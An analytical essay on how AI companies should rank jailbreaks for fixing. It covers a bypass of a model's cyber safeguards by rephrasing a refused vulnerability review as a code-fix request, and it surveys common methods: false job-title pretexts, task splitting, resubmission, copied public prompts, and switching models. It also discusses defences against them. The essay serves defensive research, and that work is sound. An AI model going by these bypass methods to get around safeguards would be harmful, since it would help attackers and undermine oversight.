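When a company decides which jailbreaks to fix first, the extra harm each one makes possible matters more than how simple or common it is, and so does how much of that harm a fix would prevent without getting in the way of honest users. A company that ranks jailbreaks by how simple or common they are can easily spend its effort on the wrong ones.

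### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards within days. The best public account of their method comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

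Moussouris describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

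This is rephrasing, and it took no special prompting skill. It worked because the two requests overlap. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate the flaws. Moussouris doesn't consider it a bypass, because repairing code is what defenders most need from a model. But it fits the broad definition of a jailbreak, because Fable refused to look for flaws and then found them when given a different instruction.

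The accounts differ on what the researchers got. Anthropic says that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris describes test scripts that people assembled from its output. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon was mainly worried that Fable would write "proofs of concept", which show that a flaw is real. These could all be the same scripts, because one way to test a repair is to check whether an attack on the flaw still works.

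### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Amazon took its findings to the Trump administration on the evening of June 11. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls on June 12. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, including those living in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

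Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as an isolated problem and should have fixed it or paused access instead.

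In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. The company said the technique had found a few simple flaws that were already known, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

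The government judged the bypass by what the model could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had obtained with it. Anthropic's evidence about what the researchers obtained is strong, because even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable.

That doesn't fully address the government's concern. Amazon used known and planted flaws, and testing on easy flaws can't show what a stronger model would find but a weaker one would miss. A better test would use the same wording on code containing flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. Anthropic's public accounts don't describe such a test, and the company says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

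The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a letter of June 26 let certain organisations use Mythos 5 again because Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a review of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. This doesn't settle whether officials changed their minds because of a better safeguard or because they had come to see the original bypass as less serious.

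### What the fix cost

Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine programming. Flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran the same tests before and after the change. The table shows the results from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

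| Type of work | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Programming: debugging from the records of running software | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable's overall programming score fell by about ten points to 54.8%, still ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. If every interrupted task scored as well as Opus normally does, the classifier would have had to interrupt about half of the programming tasks to cause that drop. It may have interrupted that many, or switching models partway through a task may lower scores more than using Opus from the start. Mercor blames the classifier, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes to the model.

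Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for Amazon's exact technique, but Mercor's results support the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that attackers can switch to other models that would find the same bugs, so most of the harm falls on defenders.

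The fix looks odd given Anthropic's own guidelines. In a later post, Anthropic lists the kinds of cybersecurity work that Fable's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classes repairing simple or already known flaws as benign, and most of what Amazon asked for seems to fit this category. Finding flaws that other models can also find falls in the next category up, which Anthropic considers low-risk but still often blocks as a precaution.

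The fix may still have been sensible for Anthropic, since it helped get a product with a very large number of users back online. But that is a commercial and political reason for putting this bypass first, and it is little evidence of how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic can also loosen a classifier later. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that lets through many more harmless biology requests than the launch version did.

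### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scores on four axes determine the level.

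| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
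| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted tester is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. People can raise the level if they think the formula leaves out something relevant, such as the lack of a quick fix, but they can't lower it.

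Ease of weaponisation and discoverability both measure how simple a jailbreak is. A false job title that anybody can think of and type would score high on both, while an attack that took a specialist months to develop would score low. Simpler jailbreaks therefore rate as more serious on this scale, provided they give the attacker something new.

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If somebody did the same today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

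Anthropic said the June bypass gave no capability gain, so it would score 0 however easy it was to use. If an assessor decided that the gain was slightly above zero, the high scores for ease and discoverability would count too. Moussouris's argument that the bypass has no real fix would then be a reason to raise the level further, which is surely not what she intended. The result depends almost entirely on how the assessor judges capability gain, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that more than anything else.

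Adding the scores may look like a mistake, because the factors that determine harm normally multiply. A jailbreak that doubles the damage per attack and is available to twice as many attackers does four times as much harm. But adding works if each point stands for a multiple, as points on the Richter scale do, because

$$\log(g \times b \times e \times d) = \log g + \log b + \log e + \log d,$$

where the letters stand for gain, breadth, ease and discoverability. The zero rule fits this too, since anything multiplied by a gain of zero is zero. The weak point is that one point would have to represent the same multiple on every axis. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, but gives no evidence that one step in discoverability matters as much as one step in capability gain.

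It also matters who scores the jailbreaks. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. A company has an interest in finding that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing beyond what weaker models offer, so outsiders need to be able to repeat the comparison. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system in November.

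The scale leaves out harms outside cybersecurity and the number of people using a jailbreak, both of which matter for setting priorities. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve hacking, so the Chinese studio whose personas deceived at least 25,000 people on dating apps would probably get no score.

In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, while the separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to both for lessons. Anthropic's scale is closer to CVSS. Ease and discoverability give some idea of how many people could use a jailbreak, but criminals may have no use for a technique even if it is easy and public.

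### Why the most common jailbreak may not come first

Counting users has the opposite problem, because it ignores what each success is worth. Expected harm takes account of both:

$$H = n \times p \times h,$$

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *h* is the extra harm from a success. Here is an invented example.

| | Common bypass | Rare bypass |
|---|---|---|
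| Attempts | 10,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Expected successes | 500 | 1 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 500 | 1,000 |

The rare bypass makes up 0.02% of attempts but two-thirds of the expected harm, so a company that fixed the jailbreaks it saw most often would leave most of the expected harm in place.

The company can't reliably tell which bypass is riskier by waiting to see which does more damage. If the two attempts using the rare bypass are independent, there is a 25% chance that both fail. The company would then record about 500 units of harm from the common bypass and none from the rare one, even though the rare one was the greater risk.

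The ranking is only as reliable as the estimate of harm, however. If a success with the rare bypass would cause 400 units of harm rather than 1,000, the common bypass ranks first. A company can check its estimate for fraud against real victims and losses, but it has to rely on expert judgement for a biological attack that has never happened, and a factor of two or three is a small error for such a guess.

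A fix also prevents only some of the harm from a bypass, and it can harm honest users. Suppose a company can prevent 80% of the harm from the common bypass but only 30% of the harm from the rare one. Fixing the common one would prevent 400 units of harm and fixing the rare one 300, so the common one should now come first. But if the common bypass is a false job title, the fix will also block people who really have that job. If that does 150 units of harm to honest users, and the other fix does them none, the net benefit of fixing the common bypass falls to 250 units, and the rare one should come first again.

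The June bypass looks like a poor candidate by this measure. In Anthropic's tests, each success added almost no harm, and Mercor's results suggest that the burden on honest programmers was considerable.

### Common bypasses or universal jailbreaks?

One view is that companies should start with common, simple bypasses. In cases where investigators know how an attacker got past a model's safeguards, the attacker usually gave a false reason, reworded the request or divided up the work. The victims include 14 companies that one amateur broke into. If the simple methods stopped working, attackers would have to spend money searching for another bypass, learn new skills or settle for a weaker model.

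A new public ranking may push companies in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a model safety index, launched on December 1, that includes a test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests. Without that measure, a company could improve its score by refusing nearly everything.

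Anthropic sets its priorities by starting from the worst outcomes, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains how it does this for biological weapons. Making such a weapon would probably take months, and Anthropic expects a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions along the way. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly any question in the field and leave the model's answers as detailed and accurate as before. Jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the model less competent are a lower priority.

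A rough calculation shows why breadth matters. If a project needs 50 answers and a bypass has an independent 90% chance of working on each question, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This exaggerates the protection, because an attacker could look up some of the missing answers elsewhere or try a different bypass. Even so, a method that works very well for getting one phishing email could be quite unreliable for a long project.

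Anthropic admits that it isn't sure about its central assumption, that a non-expert would need to keep coming back for help. Somebody might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. In the company's own trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, so short access evidently helped a great deal with planning. But every participant's plan still contained critical failures, which fits Anthropic's assumption.

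The answer affects how quickly Anthropic has to act. It had earlier forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Over a three-month project, that could mean nine to 18 days of access. Such limited access would seriously hamper someone who needs constant help, but it would be more than enough for someone who needs one good session. As of February, Anthropic had found no such public jailbreak since upgrading its classifiers in May 2025. It had found some private ones through outside testers, whom it pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Fixing those had taken longer than it hoped.

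Someone who wants to fix simple bypasses first and someone who wants to prevent catastrophes first should both give top priority to a universal jailbreak that can be found through an ordinary internet search. Anthropic considers an attacker who finds one this way the most likely threat, ahead of an attacker who discovers a universal jailbreak alone or buys a secret one. For the attacker who finds it online, copying the jailbreak is a simple bypass.

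Attackers can also switch models, which matters for both views. In July, FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that bypassing those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. If help from a model with weaker safeguards is good enough for the attacker's purpose, making Fable even harder to jailbreak would prevent very little harm. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every company, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Bringing the models with the weakest safeguards up to that standard would probably do more good than further improving the strongest.

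Fixes compete for staff time and can cause false alarms. Suppose a team can spend the next month either closing a universal biology jailbreak that only a paid tester has found, or reducing the number of hackers who get help by claiming to be security testers. No attacker is known to be using the biology jailbreak, while the hackers already have victims. But Anthropic has found that many universal jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so closing one may also close others that attackers could find. False alarms from a biology classifier would also mostly inconvenience biologists, whereas a filter that flags everyone who claims to be a security tester would hamper the people who protect the hackers' victims. That favours closing the biology jailbreak first, unless the team can stop the hackers without guessing who is telling the truth.

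## Defences against simple and repeated attempts

Software can recognise when somebody pastes in a well-known jailbreak prompt or sends the same refused request ten times, so a company can stop them without knowing who is lying. People who give false reasons or split a project across several requests are harder to stop, because each message may look exactly like an honest one. To catch them, a company has to learn more about its users or keep their conversations for longer, and much of that burden falls on honest customers.

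| Method | Defence that targets it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copied public prompt | Detector that retrains on recent prompts | It blocks some harmless prompts |
| Resubmission or rephrasing | Count of similar refused requests across an account | Researchers in sensitive fields may hit the limit |
| Pretext | Identity checks and trusted access | Users give up privacy, and some can't qualify |
| Task splitting | Review of many sessions together | The company stores conversations for longer |
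| Model switching | Comparable safeguards on older and rival models | Cheaper models refuse more honest requests |
| New accounts | Links between accounts, and sharing between companies | A wrongful ban is harder to escape |

### A detector that keeps up with public prompts

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to test whether a detector can keep up as people move on to new public prompts. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The team trained a small language model to tell them apart, using one month of correctly labelled prompts. This detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later because the popular prompts had changed.

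The team then tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. The current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the team added them to the training data as if every label were correct. They then trained a new detector on all the data so far and used it for the following week. Averaged over the period, this cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts in both cases. Retraining on the correct labels every week did no better.

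The detector learned from its own labels, so it could easily have repeated its mistakes. It seems to have avoided this because public prompts changed slowly. A new prompt usually resembled older ones enough for the detector to recognise it, and the next round of training covered whatever was new.

Retraining helped little or not at all when the team took shortcuts. When the team started with one week of correct labels and retrained monthly, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Without retraining, it missed 4.5%. In another test, the team retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, and the detector did slightly worse than with no retraining.

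Real attackers would probably do better than these results suggest. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine 76 exploits with different harmful requests, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average, and the detector was often tested on one it had already seen. The team also assumed that attackers weren't trying to avoid the detector. Shen and colleagues found that many well-known prompts started working again on GPT-3.5 after small changes.

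The retrained detector also caught only 12% and 9% of the prompts from two automated attack methods that weren't in its training data. A second system, called active monitoring, caught 59% and 40%. When a model gives a harmful answer, this system replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with each of ten other harmful requests in turn and sends each new prompt to a test model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a universal jailbreak.

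Active monitoring works only after a model has produced a harmful answer, and it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The team therefore suggests using it to alert analysts to new techniques, which they could add to the main detector's training data. Active monitoring isn't meant to catch a trick that works for only one request.

### Why votes don't show how common jailbreaks are

JailbreaksOverTime can't show how many people used public prompts, because the team chose the number of jailbreaks per day. For each day, they drew ten prompts from JailbreakChat. Half the time, on average, they favoured prompts with the most net votes, to imitate a novice. Otherwise they favoured prompts whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate somebody who follows the latest techniques. A vote also shows only that a visitor to the site liked a prompt, not how often anyone used it.

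The dataset's ratio of one jailbreak to five harmless requests is artificial for the same reason. The harmless requests came from a WildChat sample of about 19,700 real prompts, in which the team found 54 jailbreaks, or roughly one in 365. This count is incomplete because the team read only the prompts that drew an apparently harmful answer from a test model.

### Ten false alarms for every true one

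Dangerous misuse is probably much rarer than that. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is misuse and the retrained detector performs as well on real traffic as it did in the test. A million conversations would include 100 cases of misuse, and the detector would catch nearly all of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000.

| Share of conversations that are misuse | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are true |
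|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,970 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

If one in 10,000 conversations involves misuse, cutting a detector's misses from 4% to 0.3% catches about four more cases per million conversations, while halving its false alarm rate would spare 500 honest users. Once a detector misses very little, a company will often gain more by reducing false alarms than by reducing misses further.

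The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If it only withholds one answer, it inconveniences one honest user in a thousand. If it bans everyone the detector flags, ten out of every eleven bans will be mistakes.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. According to a summary by NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about hacking or biology, then a slower model to decide whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. If a second check confirmed 95% of the true alarms in the example and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 95 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so about two-thirds would be true. The improvement would be smaller if the two checks tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if the developer trained them on similar data.

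### Counting refusals across an account

A detector for public jailbreak prompts will not stop somebody who just asks again, but the company can limit how many refusals an account is allowed. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the company suspends the account after five refusals, the chance of success before the suspension falls to 23%.

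Users could easily avoid a limit on each chat by starting a new chat, as some in Kireyev's logs seem to have done, so a company would have to compare an account's conversations. It could also store the first refusal and repeat it whenever the same account sent a nearly identical request. Resubmitting a request would then achieve nothing, but an honest user couldn't easily get past a mistaken refusal. Rephrasing is harder to handle because software has to determine whether two differently worded requests have the same purpose.

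A crude limit on refusals would also often restrict some honest users. If a virologist sent 100 legitimate requests a month and each had a 5% chance of being refused, they would have a 56% chance of reaching a limit of five refusals that month. A user with a refusal rate of one in 1,000 would almost never reach it. Counting only refusals of similar requests should help, since a virologist's refusals will often concern different questions.

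OpenAI uses a less drastic response than suspension. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An honest user flagged by mistake can still use the model for most things. The overview doesn't report how often OpenAI flags users wrongly or how much harder it is to succeed by asking again under this setting.

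Reviewing whole sessions gives a company more information than a count does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that trained staff examine flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent. Staff may therefore read private conversations, though OpenAI limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. Human review can also come too late. In GAO's test, no company acted before the investigators had obtained attack plans.

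Counting refusals only works when the model refuses. The amateur who breached 14 companies met about ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions, so a limit of five refusals would have let him do a lot of damage first. Better training against rewording would help, but the gains don't always last. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and described it as much more robust than its predecessor. In November, however, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed OpenAI's report that jailbreak resistance had slipped in the next release. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the new models refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem.

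### Checking who is asking

If 50 people send a model the same request and say they are security testers, but one of them is lying, a classifier that reads only the message has to treat all 50 alike, however good it is. It must either allow the liar's request or block 49 honest people. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their tests, where AI filters caught odd-looking prompts far more often than requests framed as ordinary questions.

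Trusted access addresses this by using information from outside the conversation. The company vets some users in advance and gives them help it withholds from others. If 40 of the 49 honest testers pass the check, the company can refuse everyone else and block nine honest people instead of 49. NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive hacking and biology abilities for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards on its life-science model. Anthropic manually vets customers before exempting them from its biology classifiers.

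The nine honest people who fail the check are likely to include students, freelancers and researchers in countries where the company can't verify documents. Those who pass have to reveal who they are and perhaps what they are working on. A leak could expose this information, so some honest people will reasonably refuse the check.

Checking somebody's identity also doesn't reveal what they plan to do. The applicants who wanted to alter the chikungunya virus seem to have been real scientists, and one hacker in Cisco Talos's logs was apparently a working security consultant who also attacked systems outside his assignments. They might all have passed a check of their profession. A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer restrictions. Anthropic has found criminals using stolen API keys to run attacks, and they could do more harm with a vetted customer's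 key. I think companies should therefore watch vetted accounts more closely for sudden changes in behaviour.

### Keeping conversations for longer

Task splitting defeats a classifier that checks one message at a time, because no single message contains the whole plan. Software can look for the plan across many sessions, but only if the company has kept them. In the test set built by Pramod and colleagues, a harmful project typically took seven requests. Somebody who sent one every ten days would need two months, and a company that deleted conversations after 30 days would never have more than four of the seven at any time.

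Nearly all the conversations are innocent, and storing them for longer gives thieves more time to steal them and courts more time to demand them. Businesses with confidential data might also go elsewhere. A company could reduce the exposure by deleting the full text and keeping only short summaries or risk scores. But a summary written before anybody suspected the user could easily leave out a detail that later matters.

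Even unlimited storage wouldn't be enough against a user who spreads a project across accounts. The malware developer behind ScopeCreep used each account for one conversation, so OpenAI had to connect the accounts before it could see the project. Linking accounts through payment details, devices or code requires collecting still more information about honest users.

### Older models and new accounts

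People blocked by a strong safeguard on a new model may switch to an older one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company had put real-time classifiers against biological and chemical weapons on Claude Opus 4.6. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 less extensive protection, including refusal training and a way to report flaws, because Sonnet 4 had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's case files used Sonnet 4, among other models.

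Putting the same classifiers on every old model would close this route, but running them would cost money and produce more false alarms. The classifiers make sense only where the older model still gives dangerous help. In the bird flu case, Claude's help was mostly clerical, so a classifier might have prevented little harm. Retiring an old model removes the problem altogether, but it hurts customers who have built products on it.

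Banning a user achieves little if they can return with a new email address. OpenAI says that when it bans a user for a serious offence, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Banning a reseller's account over a bad request may also cut off a dozen unrelated customers.

When a user switches to another company's model, the first company usually can't track them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its September 2026 cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing a jailbreak prompt or a list of stolen keys reveals little about honest users. Sharing the names of banned users is riskier, since one company's mistake could shut somebody out of every major AI service. Companies do ban some users by mistake, and Anthropic overturned about 4% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2024.

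Sharing would be particularly useful against people who split one project across different companies' models. EvilTokens did this by giving OpenAI's model only the innocent-looking translation work.

### How long experts take to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two models released six months apart. The later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

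The gap between two models could have many causes. Davies, who works at AISI, also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. We would expect this difference if targeted safeguards make attacks take longer, since companies have concentrated their classifiers on biology. But refusal training on biology could also have contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the classifiers.

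Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to the engineering work that companies put into safeguards.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

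GPT-5.6 had similar problems before its launch. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol held in the test reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI published its test after OpenAI's fixes and may have used different attacks.

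We can't tell from these figures whether models have become harder to jailbreak since 2025, because the earlier times are for biology and the later ones for hacking. The figures also measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Even if that takes an expert seven hours, someone using a false job title might get one useful answer from the same model in a minute.

Still, making better prompts slower to find should keep more people on simple methods. In the earlier example, a better prompt saved an attacker $1.80 per answer. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a ten-minute search pays for itself after ten answers, and a seven-hour search after about 390. Someone who wants thousands of answers would still do the longer search, and anyone who copies the prompt once it is published pays nothing for the search. Automation could also make expert hours a poor measure of cost. In February 2026,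 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these defences depend on the developer running the model, so they don't work on a downloaded open-weight model. The developer can train the model to refuse, but the user can retrain it. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

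Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, strong safeguards on closed models will delay criminals' access to a hacking ability by months. That delay can still be valuable, because software companies can use it to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight models will be able to exploit.

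Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models by excluding it from the training data. AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective. However, the protection might not survive if somebody later trains the model further, and the developer couldn't undo that because it can't recall downloaded copies.

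A closed-model company can't do much about this alone. Even if it makes its own model very hard to misuse, attackers can carry out the same fraud or break-in with another model. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard would help with models that companies host themselves, if the companies with the weakest safeguards adopt it. For models already on people's computers, the remaining defences are outside the AI industry, with the software makers, email providers and banks that the attacker still has to get past.
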